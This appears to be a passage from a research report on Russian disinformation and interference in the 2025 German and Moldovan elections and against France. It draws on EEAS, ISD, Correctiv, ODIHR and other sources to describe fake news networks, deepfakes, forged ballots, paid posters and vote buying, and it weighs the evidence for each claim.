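The sequence is weak evidence of central planning, because the electoral calendar partly explains it. Party leaders are known long in advance, but nobody can convincingly forge a ballot paper until the real one exists. The pattern is more useful for forecasting. Storm-1516 had released videos of supposed ballot fraud in Pennsylvania and Georgia before the 2024 American election, so German officials had good reason to expect something similar in the final week of the campaign.

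### Smears of the candidates

The video about Habeck featured a person presented as the victim of abuse he had supposedly committed years earlier. Its release gave a rare hint of how the operators looked for distributors in Germany. A right-wing influencer who calls himself "Ganesha" wrote on X in early December that he had turned down paid posts from a "patriotic shop" and so had not shared "something that was almost certainly fake news". According to *Influence operation exposed*, an investigation for Correctiv by Hock, Bernhard and colleagues (2025), he meant the Habeck story. Later that month he shared the story about Kenyan workers, joking that neither Putin nor Trump had paid him. His account is unconfirmed, and two other people who spread the network's stories denied that anyone had offered them money.

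In the story about the paintings, Habeck and his Green colleague Claudia Roth had supposedly helped Ukrainians steal 50 works worth 100 million euros from the Gemäldegalerie, a Berlin museum. The museum had allegedly received only 50,000 euros in compensation, through an account that led back to Ukraine's national bank. *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025), a study by the American cyber security company Recorded Future, traced the video to nrtv.online, one of Storm-1516's new sites. The story made the Greens look corrupt and presented support for Ukraine as theft from Germans.

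Merz faced attacks from several sources. One story falsely claimed that he was hospitalised in 2017 after a suicide attempt. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, the Russian group that shares influencers with Storm-1516, released a video accusing him of abuse, and Overload's operators made him one of their main targets. His party had been in opposition, but he supported Ukraine and was the likely next chancellor, so the attacks on him fit the EEAS's description better than they fit a simple campaign against the government.

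The evidence linking attacks on Scholz to Russia is more mixed. According to one false story, his villa in Los Angeles had burned down in the wildfires of January 2025 and he intended to sue the United States. The footage of the supposed villa showed the city's police academy. According to another story, he was asking parliament to declare a state of emergency. ISD reports both without tying them to a particular network, so they may have begun with domestic users. The link to Russia is clearer for Operation Undercut, which is related to Doppelgänger and also run by the Social Design Agency. Its accounts attacked Scholz on 9gag, a meme platform popular in Germany.

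Some of the smears were clumsy. One portrayed Faber, the defence committee chair, as a Russian agent, which was implausible because he staunchly supported Ukraine. He told Correctiv that he "would have expected more sophistication from Russian propaganda". The deepfake about him came out one day before the coalition collapsed, and hardly anyone noticed it.

### The 102 fake news sites

Storm-1516's operators prepared far more websites than they needed for these stories. *Russian Propagandist Turns His Sights to German Election* (Pfaller, Schmid and Sadeghi, 2025), a joint analysis by NewsGuard and Correctiv, counted 102 German-language sites a month before the vote. The first dated from July 2024, but most appeared after the coalition broke up. Recorded Future found 94 sites that the operators had registered between 21 November and 5 January, fifteen of them on a single day. These registrations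 began nine days after politicians agreed on the election date.

The sites posed as national media or as local outlets in cities such as Berlin, Hamburg and Munich. Some used the names of defunct newspapers, including *Berliner Tageblatt* and *Hamburger Anzeiger*. Most stayed empty or inactive until 7 January, when 443 posts appeared on 74 of them.

Most of these posts were reworded articles from RT, pro-Russian blogs and right-wing media such as *Compact*, and few were outright inventions. Recorded Future's analysts thought the operators had also copied *Der Spiegel* and the Marxist newspaper *Junge Welt*, whose politics have little in common with the AfD's. The copied articles made each site look like a working newsroom, so the operators could place an occasional fabrication among ordinary news.

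The number of sites therefore measures preparation. Alliance4Europe documented only eleven false claims that Storm-1516 and the Foundation to Battle Injustice spread in Germany between the start of November and mid-February. Having more than a hundred sites for so few stories suggests that the operators expected to lose some or were saving them for later.

The operators made little effort to hide the connections between their sites. Correctiv's reporters started from Presseneu, which had published the story about Kenyan workers, and found two similar sites on the same server. The registration records combined random names and addresses in a recurring pattern, and similar Gmail addresses linked the sites in groups of three. These traces allowed the reporters and the volunteers of gnidaproject to identify dozens more sites, most of them before the operators had used them for a fake.

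### Immigration, the economy and Ukrainian refugees

Immigration dominated the campaign for domestic reasons. Foreigners were involved in attacks in Mannheim, Aschaffenburg and Munich. During the campaign, the CDU and CSU proposed a bill to tighten migration policy and accepted the AfD's votes for it, breaking with the mainstream parties' practice of not cooperating with the far right. The bill failed, but the vote caused a public outcry. This makes it hard to separate what foreign operators added to the debate from what Germans were already saying.

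The false report about Kenya fitted into this quarrel. Presseneu asked in its headline whether a "new migration crisis" was on the horizon, and cited as evidence two articles that someone had paid African news outlets to publish. A few hours later, influencers were sharing the report on X and Telegram, including Alina Lipp, a pro-Russian activist with more than 180,000 Telegram subscribers. In another story, Storm-1516 falsely claimed that a Muslim had murdered a real missing person.

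Doppelgänger's operators used seven new brands to cover different disputes. Kriminal Radar covered crime and encouraged fear of migrants, Tageswirtschaft covered the economy, and Östlicher Wind published material for eastern Germans that was hostile to the EU, the United States and Ukraine. The other four covered the armed forces, national pride, social values and world affairs. Tageswirtschaft also carried what looked like an advertisement for the AfD.

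The operators' accounts wrote about struggling carmakers, job losses at banks and falling demand for electric cars, and blamed these problems on support for Ukraine. Between 9 and 19 January they shared both genuine and fake articles. Germany's economy was weak, so many readers would have found nothing false in these posts, which count as manipulation only because fake accounts spread them.

There is less evidence on energy. The EEAS says Russian operators blamed the government for energy problems, and Recorded Future found that Storm-1516's sites stressed energy policy. But the individual fakes that researchers describe are mostly about jobs, companies and the cost of sanctions, and none of the best-known is about energy prices.

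According to the EEAS, Overload and Storm-1516 falsely blamed Ukrainian refugees for terrorism and other crimes, while anonymous Telegram channels circulated forged documents about Ukrainian interference in the election. The Foundation to Battle Injustice claimed that the Greens and Ukraine were recruiting young people and migrants to commit crimes in Germany so they could blame the AfD.

Alliance4Europe found that Stephan Protschka, an AfD member of the German parliament, repeated this last claim on Facebook, X and Telegram, and that several of the party's local branches shared his Facebook post. Sharing a false story does not show that he acted as a proxy, so the EEAS's definition covers only the foundation's role.

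### Terror warnings and forged ballots

From 10 January, the accounts behind Overload's German campaign turned from stories about antisemitism to the election. ISD's *Coordinated disinformation network uses AI, media impersonation to target German election* (2025) identified 48 accounts that posted the videos. It also found 22 posts in January with false or misleading claims about terrorist threats. One claimed that explosives had been planted near polling stations. Another said that 68% of Germans were too afraid to leave the house on election day.

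Many of the warnings cited foreign institutions to appear credible. A fake France 24 report said the French security services were advising people to avoid public places in Germany, and other posts attributed similar warnings to the CIA and Mossad, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. None of these agencies had issued such a warning.

Researchers disagree about whom the videos were meant to reach. Recorded Future thinks the operators wanted to influence German opinion and reduce turnout, and points to videos that told Germans to stay away from the polls for their own safety. ISD found posts in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Japanese, but none in German, and concludes that the operators were trying to mislead foreign observers and keep fact-checkers busy. The languages are strong evidence for ISD's view, at least for the accounts it studied, because anyone trying to keep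 German voters at home would presumably write in German. The calls to abstain may have been intended to make the election look dangerous to people abroad.

The forged ballots, by contrast, were aimed directly at Germans. On 18 February, five days before the vote, posts on X showed supposed Leipzig ballot papers without the AfD. *Fact Check* (Malashenko, 2025), published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reported that the city called the papers fakes and ruled out a printing error, and that the official sample ballot listed the party.

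A second video, which appeared to come from Hamburg, showed a pair of hands opening postal votes and a person then shredding ballots for the AfD. Hamburg's election office responded on 20 February, according to the Irish news site The Journal. Euromaidan Press' *Russia spreads fake videos to sway German elections toward pro-Russian AfD* explained that the envelopes had the wrong colour, labels and flaps.

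Germany's interior ministry said it had evidence linking both videos to Storm-1516, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported. Correctiv and gnidaproject had already reached the same conclusion from the accounts that spread the videos. Both videos suggested that officials were cheating the AfD, which gave its supporters a reason to vote and, if the party did badly, a reason to reject the result. The terror warnings could instead have frightened voters of any party. The EEAS groups the videos and the warnings together as attacks on the vote, although they would push turnout in different directions.

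### What AI made and what people staged

AI did most of the routine writing. Gnida Project's *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* found that the sites carried mostly the same material, which AI had reworded for each one. Recorded Future found stray formatting symbols in headlines and articles, a typical sign of text copied from a language model without being checked.

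Russian accounts also spread AI-generated pictures of German landscapes in chaos, which the EEAS says were meant to discredit one party and promote its opponents. ISD found that the AfD also used AI-generated content in its campaign, so such a picture is not by itself evidence of a foreign source.

Overload's operators mainly used AI to alter the sound of real videos. To a video of a British police volunteer talking about his work, they added a voice, probably synthetic, that warns of major attacks in Germany. They doctored a Thanksgiving greeting by the University of Virginia's president in the same way, so that it seemed to recommend the AfD. ISD's analysts noticed that the voice often became robotic once the video cut from the speaker to stock footage. This method takes less work than making a convincing deepfake, because the operators only have to match the speaker's lips briefly.

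A smaller operation used ChatGPT to write posts in German. OpenAI reported in *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (2025) that it had banned accounts, apparently from Russia, that generated texts about the election and texts criticizing NATO and the United States. The texts appeared on a Telegram channel that posed as independent local news and had 1,755 subscribers. A Portal Kombat site regularly republished the channel's posts word for word. An X account with more than 27,000 followers and an AI-generated profile picture posted other texts supporting the AfD.

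The users also asked ChatGPT for contact details of German opposition activists and bloggers, and had it translate short messages from Russian. Some of the messages discussed when to post and others mentioned payments, which suggests that several people were coordinating paid work.

The forged ballots were an older kind of deception. Faults in the paper envelopes exposed the Hamburg video as fake, so someone had evidently printed props and filmed them. Other fakes took even less work. Someone cropped a photograph of Scholz reaching out to Baerbock so that she seemed to be snubbing him, when she was talking to another person. The story about Scholz's villa used real footage with a false description.

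It is unclear how some of the fakes were made. ISD lists the abuse allegations against candidates among the uses of AI, while Alliance4Europe more cautiously called the network's videos "staged or AI-manipulated". Storm-1516 had used both actors and deepfakes before, so it could have used either for the allegation against Habeck.

ISD also compared 100 public reports on foreign manipulation around the German elections of 2017, 2021 and 2025. It found 88 mentions of AI in the reports on 2025 and no substantial reports of AI-generated interference before then. ChatGPT was mentioned most often, 45 times, followed by Perplexity, an AI search engine, with 24 mentions. These figures reflect how much researchers and journalists wrote about AI, but they are a poor measure of how often operators used it, because a report may mention a chatbot that wasn't used to produce a fake.

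### Was Elon Musk's support for the AfD foreign interference?

The most prominent foreign voice in the campaign was Elon Musk, the owner of X, who openly supported the AfD and hosted a live conversation with its leader, Alice Weidel, on his platform. ISD places the conversation two weeks before the vote, but the news reports it cites date from 9 January, more than six weeks before.

Some German fact-checkers treat Musk's involvement as interference. The broadcaster DW wrote that he "meddled" in the election by spreading false and misleading claims on X. *Facts against Fakes*, a newsletter from GADMO, EDMO's hub for Germany and Austria, cited Russian disinformation campaigns and a tech billionaire together as examples of heavy foreign influence on the election campaign. On this view, the problem is an outsider's power over a national vote. Musk had a huge audience and owned the platform that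 carried his message, and after Donald Trump took office on 20 January he also worked for the American government. ISD thinks this combination probably made the AfD look more credible. X has limited reach among German voters, but newspapers and broadcasters covered his statements widely.

Musk, however, spoke under his own name, so voters could take his nationality, wealth and politics into account. Foreign politicians and business leaders often comment on other countries' elections, and a rule against open endorsements would also stop Europeans from backing American candidates. An open endorsement is not a covert operation, even if it includes a false claim. ISD includes Musk in its study but calls him a "high-profile amplifier", and notes that such people are not usually considered to engage in foreign information manipulation.

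The EEAS count excludes his endorsement for two reasons. The definition requires manipulative and coordinated behaviour, which an open statement of support does not involve, and the EEAS concentrates on Russia and China. The first reason would also exclude a Russian billionaire's endorsement of the AfD under his own name. The second is a choice about what to monitor, and would exclude even a covert American operation.

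The answer would change if X had secretly given posts by Musk or the AfD more prominence than its ordinary rules allowed. Users would then have mistaken the owner's preference for the interest of other users, which is the kind of deception the definition is meant to cover. ISD says the effect of Musk's support is difficult to assess without more data from X, and outsiders would need the same data to find out whether X had favoured one side.

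## What happened around the Moldovan election of September 2025?

Moldova elected a new parliament on 28 September 2025. President Maia Sandu's Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), which wants Moldova to join the EU, kept its majority with 55 of the 101 seats. The Patriotic Bloc, a pro-Russian alliance of the Socialists, the Communists and two smaller parties, came second with 26.

The EEAS's threat report wrongly dates this vote to October and twice calls it a presidential election. Sandu was not a candidate in 2025, although many of the fakes were about her.

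### Why did the number of incidents double?

Moldova has been a candidate for EU membership since 2022. In autumn 2024 its voters chose in a referendum to write the goal of joining into the constitution, by a margin that DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) calls razor-thin. They also re-elected Sandu, who beat the former prosecutor general Alexandr Stoianoglo in a run-off, according to The Record's *Russia steps up disinformation efforts to sway Moldova's parliamentary vote* (2025).

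Moldova's government answers to parliament, so neither vote decided who would govern. PAS had held 63 seats there since 2021, and a defeat could have stalled EU accession within a year of the referendum. Moldovans widely saw the election as decisive for EU integration, according to *Republic of Moldova, Parliamentary Elections, 28 September 2025* (2026), the final report by observers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The election gave Russia a second chance to block EU integration, which voters had only narrowly backed in the referendum.

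The interference also seems to have shifted from buying votes towards spreading disinformation. Much of it ran through Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman. In 2023 a court sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison for fraud and money laundering, and the Constitutional Court banned his party. Moldova's police chief, Viorel Cernăuțeanu, said that Shor's campaigns were mainly about money in 2024 and focused on disinformation in 2025, according to *Russian fake news network wants to influence elections in Moldova* (2025), by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The EEAS counts deceptive content but not bribes, so if Shor's organisers shifted effort from buying votes to posting, Moldova's total would have risen even if the overall interference had not.

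A stricter law may have encouraged this change. In June 2025, parliament widened the definition of electoral corruption to include promising voters a benefit, and many people told ODIHR's observers that the new penalties were a strong deterrent. The law cannot have started the change, however, because Shor's associates were already paying people to post online before it passed.

The operators also had channels in place before the election. During the 2024 votes, they had started using channels against Moldova that were previously used against Ukraine, according to EUvsDisinfo, the EEAS's website for exposing Russian disinformation. On the EEAS's map of the most active channels of 2025, those aimed at Moldova form a separate cluster at the edge. Influential Telegram and X accounts, and parts of Storm-1516's network, link this cluster to the Russian state media at the centre, so stories could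 easily pass between them. The EEAS also monitored more closely, which raised the count by an unknown amount.

### From April to election day

The speaker of parliament announced the election date on 17 April 2025. Operation Overload's operators began targeting Moldova that month, but the announcement may not have prompted them, since a regular election was already due that year.

In April, Storm-1516's operators were concentrating on Armenia, which would not vote until June 2026. They turned to Moldova as its election approached, and their output about it peaked in September. Storm-1516 worked on a much smaller scale than Overload. The EEAS plots Storm-1516's monthly output on an axis that ends at 16 items, and Overload's on one that ends at 140. Storm-1516's stories take more preparation than Overload's videos, which may be why the operators saved most of them for the last weeks before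 the vote.

The themes followed roughly the same three stages as in Germany. The early smears targeted Sandu and the prime minister, Dorin Recean. During the campaign, the operators added allegations of censorship, exploited protests and strikes, blamed the government for economic and energy problems, and claimed that war with Russia was imminent. The war in Ukraine had in fact brought high inflation and higher energy prices to Moldova, so a voter could blame the government for both without having seen any Russian content.

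### Four lines of attack on Sandu and her party

The EEAS sorts the attacks on Moldova's leaders into four groups: immorality, corruption, obedience to foreign powers and loss of sovereignty.

The crudest allegations of immorality were false claims that PAS exploited minors. Other content portrayed Sandu as a threat to traditional values and appealed to hostility toward LGBTQ+ people. Such hostility was also present in ordinary politics. ODIHR's observers reported that people at a campaign event of Our Party, which won six seats, called for violence against LGBTQ+ people and that the party's leader appeared to endorse the idea. On 19 September, nine days before the vote, UNN reported that pro-Russian outlets were using fake medical documents to discredit Sandu.

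Storm-1516's operators promoted fake corruption stories claiming that the leaders of Moldova and Armenia, or their families, had taken public resources for themselves. The network had already made the same accusation against Zelensky.

Claims about foreign control portrayed Sandu's government as serving the EU, NATO or individual member states such as France. The Moldovan fact-checkers StopFals debunked one such story, that the Central Election Commission had allowed EU countries to interfere in the vote. The story made the government look like a puppet and the coming result look rigged.

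The fourth group of stories warned that Moldova would lose its independence, usually to Romania. In the best-documented example, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) claimed in September that the EU was preparing to occupy Moldova and that NATO planned to threaten Transnistria from the Ukrainian port of Odesa. Transnistria is a strip of eastern Moldova that pro-Russian separatists control. The SVR also said that Moldovans would take to the streets to defend their rights after "gross falsifications" of the results. The state news agency TASS and other Russian media repeated the claims.

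The SVR made these claims openly, but the EEAS treats such statements as part of the manipulation because covert networks later spread them. It says the SVR took on a more visible role in 2025 and made similar accusations about plots in Serbia and Georgia. In its activity report, the EEAS interprets the claim about Moldova as preparation for a confrontation after the election, which fits the prediction of street protests.

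Other false stories made the supposed threat of war more specific. Kyiv Independent's *Russian disinformation sets the stage for Transnistria provocations ahead of Moldova's elections* described a campaign in which pro-Kremlin voices claimed to be worried that fighting could break out in Transnistria. Another rumour linked Moldova's routine twice-yearly call-up for national service to the war in Ukraine. The Defence Ministry denied it to journalists but, according to ODIHR, published little or nothing about it on its own website or social media.

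### Why was so much of it in Western European languages?

The EEAS's view that the attacks on Sandu in Western European languages were meant for a wider European public is plausible. A video in French or German could do little to reduce the PAS vote in Moldova, but it could make Sandu's government look corrupt or dangerous to people in France and Germany, whose governments must agree before Moldova can join the EU. Such content would remain useful to Russia even after a PAS victory.

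Moldovans living abroad were probably not the main audience, because they can read Romanian or Russian and a campaign meant mainly for them would have little reason to use other languages. They were still a plausible audience, since they cast 277,964 votes, about 17% of the total, and many live in the EU.

Habit may also partly explain the choice of language. Overload's accounts on X already posted in Western European languages, and the operators may have kept using them when they added Moldova to their subjects. This explanation is compatible with the EEAS's, since operators who wanted to reach Western Europeans would have chosen those languages in the first place. Nobody has shown who watched the videos.

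Some of the content was aimed at Moldovans rather than foreign audiences. Storm-1516's operators set up a group of websites for Moldovan readers, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova appears in the EEAS's Moldovan cluster. But the campaign that Moldovans were most likely to encounter ran through TikTok, Telegram, Facebook advertisements and the Church.

### Paid posters, advertisements and priests

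An undercover BBC reporter joined a network that promised to pay people for posting pro-Russian propaganda and false stories about PAS. Marocico and Mirodan (2025) report in *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* that the network also paid recruits to find supporters of the pro-Russian opposition, record them secretly and conduct a supposed opinion poll in the name of an organisation that did not exist. Because recruits sought out opposition supporters, the poll could not measure public opinion, but it could have been used to show the opposition ahead and make a later defeat look like fraud.

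The reporter and 34 other recruits attended secret online seminars, where they learned to use ChatGPT to write posts that would look like their own opinions. The coordinator, a woman from Transnistria, promised up to 3,000 lei (about 150 euros) a month, less than a fifth of the average Moldovan wage. The money came through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under sanctions, according to EDMO's *Republic of Moldova before elections* (2025), a series of briefings on the campaign.

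DFRLab traces the operation to at least 2024 and also reports that it paid "activists". Moldova Live's *BBC Uncovers Russian-Funded Network Paying Moldovans to Spread Disinformation Before Elections* cites DFRLab's finding that the network had links to Shor and had collected more than 55 million views on TikTok since January. That is about 22 views per inhabitant in a country of about 2.5 million people, though many of the views may have come from the same users, from people abroad or from bots.

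This arrangement is harder to detect than a network of bots because the accounts belong to real Moldovans who write in their own languages. Only the hidden payment and instructions distinguish them from ordinary opposition volunteers. The evidence for both is strong, since the BBC's reporter took part in the scheme herself and ODIHR considered the findings of the BBC, Bloomberg and other outlets credible.

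Shor also bought advertisements, and a single proxy ran about 69% of them before Meta deleted it, according to EDMO's briefing for 10 to 17 September. The advertisements claimed that PAS persecuted the Orthodox Church, had impoverished the country and imposed censorship, would rig the vote abroad, and would never get Moldova into the EU. They dealt with the everyday complaints of Moldovan voters, whereas Overload's videos presented Sandu to foreigners as a disreputable leader.

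Russian-backed networks also recruited Orthodox priests by taking them on pilgrimages to Moscow, and the priests then spread anti-EU messages on Telegram. EDMO's *Republic of Moldava two days before the elections* (2025) describes the scheme, which a Reuters investigation also documented. On 26 September a religious Telegram channel called Salt and Light urged its readers to vote for the Patriotic Bloc. A priest who recommends a party to his parishioners is expressing an opinion, as Elon Musk was when he endorsed the AfD, but these priests had sponsors their parishioners did not know about.

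Bloomberg obtained documents that set out a Russian plan for the election. According to EDMO, the plan had four parts: recruiting Moldovans abroad to vote at polling stations in the EU, paying for protests, running disinformation campaigns on social media and blackmailing officials. Its ultimate aim was to remove Sandu from power. The documents don't show whether the plan was carried out. The paid posters closely match the third part, and ODIHR notes media reports that organisers had paid members of minorities and other vulnerable groups to protest, but its report contains nothing comparable about blackmail.

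### What did AI do, and what did people film?

The EEAS singles out the Moldovan election as a case where operators used AI-generated or AI-altered video to impersonate particular people. In the week of the vote, Kyiv Post reported that deepfake videos of Sandu were spreading online. ODIHR's observers also found unlabelled deepfakes, including one containing a claim that the price of gas would fall by 50% in September. The purpose of the claim is not obvious, but in a country with high energy bills, anyone who believed it would have been angry with the government once the bills arrived.

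The EEAS says AI impersonations are becoming more sophisticated and gives the Moldovan election as an example, but it also says average viewers could easily recognise the AI-generated videos of Storm-1516 and Overload as fake. Both statements could be true if other operators made the best impersonations, or if a few were good and most were poor.

With ChatGPT, paid posters who had no experience of political writing could produce a steady supply of differently worded posts. This made the scheme cheaper to run and its posts harder to link by their wording, but the organisers still had to find, train and pay the recruits.

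Storm-1516's operators, by contrast, produced their footage of polling stations offline, which requires access to a real polling station or a set that looks like one. In Germany, mistakes in printed props had exposed the video of the Hamburg ballots, and filming in a real polling station avoids that risk. A real station also makes a claim of fraud more credible, because viewers recognise the room even if they cannot tell what is happening in it.

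### The fake accounts on TikTok

In September 2025, TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 fake accounts that had tried to discredit the government and promote the opposition. Their comments had similar themes, and the EEAS says AI may have written them. The EEAS is right to be cautious, because people who copy from a common script also produce similar comments. TikTok reported that some of the activity probably came from commenters for hire in Bangladesh, though they may also have used AI.

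ODIHR also cites figures that TikTok released on 16 September. The company said it had removed more than 100,000 fake accounts and blocked the creation of over 250,000 spam accounts in Moldova, and had prevented 2.2 million fake likes. These account totals are much larger than 13,000, probably because they include ordinary spam, such as accounts that sell followers or advertise products. The 13,000 accounts are the better measure of political manipulation, though TikTok could count only the networks it had found.

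TikTok's findings show whom the accounts supported but not who paid for them. The Romanian investigative outlet Context came a little closer to identifying who was behind one case, reporting that Vietnamese bots were boosting a Moldovan news page whose administrators were in Russia and Thailand. ODIHR received no comparable data from Meta, Google or Telegram, none of which agreed to meet its observers. TikTok therefore seems central to the problem partly because it disclosed the most.

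Not all the inauthentic support on TikTok went to pro-Russian parties. The Central Election Commission found that a coordinated network of fake accounts had promoted Democracy at Home, a party also backed by George Simion, the leader of a Romanian nationalist party. Democracy at Home reported spending only 10,474 euros on its campaign, none of it on social networks, and received 88,679 votes and six seats. That is about 12 cents per vote, compared with more than a euro for PAS. Acting on a complaint from PAS and evidence from the police, the commission took away Democracy at Home's public funding. The case does not show that the fake accounts won the seats, because a party can also become popular on TikTok without them.

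### Vote buying, cyberattacks and bomb threats

False stories were one part of the interference. The authorities told ODIHR that a network around Shor, directed from Russia, had also tried to buy votes, using cryptocurrency and cards connected to accounts at Promsvyazbank. The police chief said investigators had identified schemes involving more than 138,000 accounts and transactions since the 2024 votes. Organisers coordinated voters through dozens of Telegram groups and an app called TAITO.

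These tools also collected personal data, which may explain an unusual rise in the number of Moldovans registering to vote in Russia. About 13,000 people pre-registered there, compared with 1,125 the year before. On election day, officials found 68 voters missing from their local lists because someone had registered them abroad, mostly in Russia. Some of these voters had never lived outside Moldova. Some of the people ODIHR interviewed suspected that supporters of more polling stations in Russia had inflated the pre-registration figure.

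Prime Minister Recean said that Moldova's public infrastructure had faced more than 1,000 cyberattacks by 24 September. The national cyber security agency also took down a fake Central Election Commission website whose address resembled the real one, a technique Doppelgänger's operators use to imitate newspapers. On election day, the authorities responded to a large attack by blocking the hosting service host.md, which took about 4,000 websites offline. Recean said that separate attacks on the election commission's site and some polling stations abroad did not disrupt the vote.

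Bomb threats also targeted polling stations for voters from Transnistria and bridges over the Nistru, the river that separates Transnistria from most of the country. Others targeted polling stations in Belgium, Italy, Spain, Romania and the United States. In Germany, warnings of attacks had appeared in Overload's videos. In Moldova, the threats interrupted voting at several polling stations and held up traffic on the bridges. At the same time, posts claimed that many bridges were closed for construction. ODIHR's observers found that this was untrue, but they did see long queues of vehicles, which could easily have led waiting drivers to believe the rumour.

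### The result and the observers' findings

The table lists the parties that entered parliament. The vote and seat counts come from ODIHR, and each percentage is a party's share of the 1,578,722 valid votes.

| Party or bloc | Votes | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) | 792,557 | 50.2% | 55 |
| Patriotic Bloc | 381,984 | 24.2% | 26 |
| Alternativa Bloc | 125,706 | 8.0% | 8 |
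| Our Party | 97,852 | 6.2% | 6 |
| Democracy at Home | 88,679 | 5.6% | 6 |

Turnout was 52%. PAS lost eight seats compared with 2021 but won more than twice as many votes as the Patriotic Bloc. It passed half of the valid votes by only about 3,200. Its majority in parliament was more comfortable because votes for parties below the threshold did not count towards seats.

The observers concluded that the election was competitive and offered a clear choice, but that foreign interference, illegal funding, cyberattacks and widespread disinformation had marred it. They rated the voting positively in 99% of the 1,314 polling stations they visited. They found that the deceptive content, most of which opposed PAS, the EU and NATO, made it harder for voters to form a well-founded opinion.

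ODIHR also criticised the Moldovan authorities. On 26 September, two days before the vote, the election commission excluded the party Moldova Mare, citing illegal funding, and removed Heart of Moldova's candidates from the Patriotic Bloc's list after a court ruling about illegal funding. Moldova Mare's last appeal failed only hours before the polls closed. ODIHR did not dispute that illegal funding was a problem, but found that such late decisions had limited the parties' right to an effective remedy.

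The electoral commission opened 12 polling stations for voters from Transnistria, down from 30 in 2024, and cut the number of ballots from 90,000 to 23,500. It cited low turnout in earlier elections, and the intelligence service had warned of security risks and vote buying. Two of the stations ran out of ballots. Even if voters had cast the other 66,500 ballots for opposition parties that won seats, PAS would still have had 51% of the votes that counted towards seats, probably enough for a narrow majority.

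These decisions gave the opposition real grievances, which people making false claims of fraud could exploit. Some opposition politicians also complained that the government treated criticism as a threat to peace and used warnings about Russia for its own campaign. This was partly fair, because PAS presented the election as a choice between the EU and the loss of sovereignty to Russia, and not every opposition party was pro-Russian. But the government had not invented the threat, since ODIHR found the evidence of a Russian-funded network credible.

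After the polls closed, Igor Dodon, one of the Patriotic Bloc's leaders, accused PAS of fraud, refused to accept the result and claimed victory at a small protest outside the election commission. His bloc held another protest the next day. The bloc asked the Constitutional Court not to confirm the result but submitted no evidence, and the court confirmed it on 16 October. The protests were far smaller than the uprising the SVR had predicted.

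### The turn to Armenia

After the Moldovan election, the operators of both Overload and Storm-1516 directed most of their work at Armenia. Overload's operators expanded efforts there that had been limited until July. The EEAS describes a shift from Moldova to Armenia, but Storm-1516's operators had begun targeting Armenia in April, before they turned to Moldova and more than a year before the Armenian election.

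Armenia had given Russia reasons for concern. Its parliament had passed a law backing the start of the EU accession process, and its government had frozen its participation in a Russian-led military alliance and drafted a peace agreement with Azerbaijan without Moscow. Armenia and Moldova both had governments that were moving away from Russia and faced parliamentary elections.

The stories about Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan closely resembled those about Sandu. They accused him of exploiting minors, embezzling public money and serving the EU and NATO. They claimed that Turkey and Azerbaijan would absorb Armenia, just as the stories about Sandu claimed that Romania would absorb Moldova. Some also claimed that Pashinyan wanted to replace Christian symbols with Islamic ones.

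The resemblance alone is weak evidence of a common plan, since the operators similarly accused leaders elsewhere of corruption and obedience to Brussels. Two networks with different methods both changed their main target after the same election. This timing is stronger evidence, and it suggests that their operators were following the same political priorities, whether or not they coordinated. The EEAS expected them to use similar infrastructure against Armenia before its vote in June 2026.

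## Why was France targeted so often without a national election?

France was the target of 107 incidents in 2025, five fewer than Ukraine, although its next local elections were not due until March 2026 and its next presidential election until 2027. The most common explanation is that Russia targets France because France supports Ukraine. This fits Storm-1516's stories fairly well, though the evidence is mostly about timing. It explains only part of Russia's campaigns against France in Africa, and almost none of the campaign against France's Rafale fighter jet, because that campaign served Chinese interests.

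### Five stories in four months

In April 2025, Huet, Sadeghi and Labbe, in *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, a report for NewsGuard, described five false stories that Storm-1516 had spread about France since December 2024:

- A migrant from Chad confessed to raping a 12-year-old in France.
- Zelensky secretly bought a French private bank, Milleis Banque, for 1.2 billion euros.
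- Members of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian Islamist group, vowed to burn down Notre-Dame.
- Brigitte Macron, the president's wife, abused a pupil when she was a teacher.
- Emmanuel Macron had an affair with a man who later died of AIDS.

The five stories appeared in 38,877 posts, which had 55.8 million views. In the previous four months, the network had spread only one story about France, in 938 posts with 845,000 views. Posts rose about 41-fold and views about 66-fold. A European security source attributed all five stories to Storm-1516.

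The increase looks so large partly because the earlier months, August to November 2024, were unusually quiet, when the operators were busy with the American presidential election. *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026), a later NewsGuard review, counted 12 Storm-1516 stories about France and Germany in 2024. Three were about Germany, which leaves at least nine about France. Only one of those dates from August to November, and at most two of the five later stories came out in December, so at least six must have appeared between January and July. France held a snap parliamentary election and prepared for the Paris Olympics in those months, and the network exploited both. The operators were therefore returning to an earlier target in the winter of 2024–25.

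In all of 2025, the review found 17 stories about France, 12 about Germany and one about both. France's total was roughly double that of 2024. The EEAS found that Storm-1516's total output had also nearly doubled, so the share aimed at France may have changed little.

The French and German stories together had 97 million views on X in the first half of 2025 and 147 million in the second. Stories about France accounted for 171 million of the year's views, according to *The Economist*'s *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person or bot can produce many. Only about 3% of the posts about the first five stories (1,284 of 38,877) came from accounts based in France, and the posts were in twelve languages. Much of the audience may therefore have been abroad.

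Other counts conflict on whether attacks on France increased. The EEAS total fell by 30%, but the earlier period included the snap election and the Olympics. *The Economist* reported that VIGINUM, which uses different categories, detected more than 150 foreign campaigns between March 2025 and early April 2026, more than twice as many as in the previous 18 months. That is nearly three times as many per month. VIGINUM's later period included the campaign for the March 2026 local elections, when the agency had reason to look harder.

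### Do the attacks follow French support for Ukraine?

*The Economist* reports that each of the five stories came out after Macron spoke in support of Ukraine or European rearmament. In January 2025, for example, the video threatening Notre-Dame appeared six days after he warned the French military that Russia would remain a danger for years. A French officer who works on information attacks told Huet and colleagues that Storm-1516 is among the first networks to react whenever French support increases, and that "the others follow right behind".

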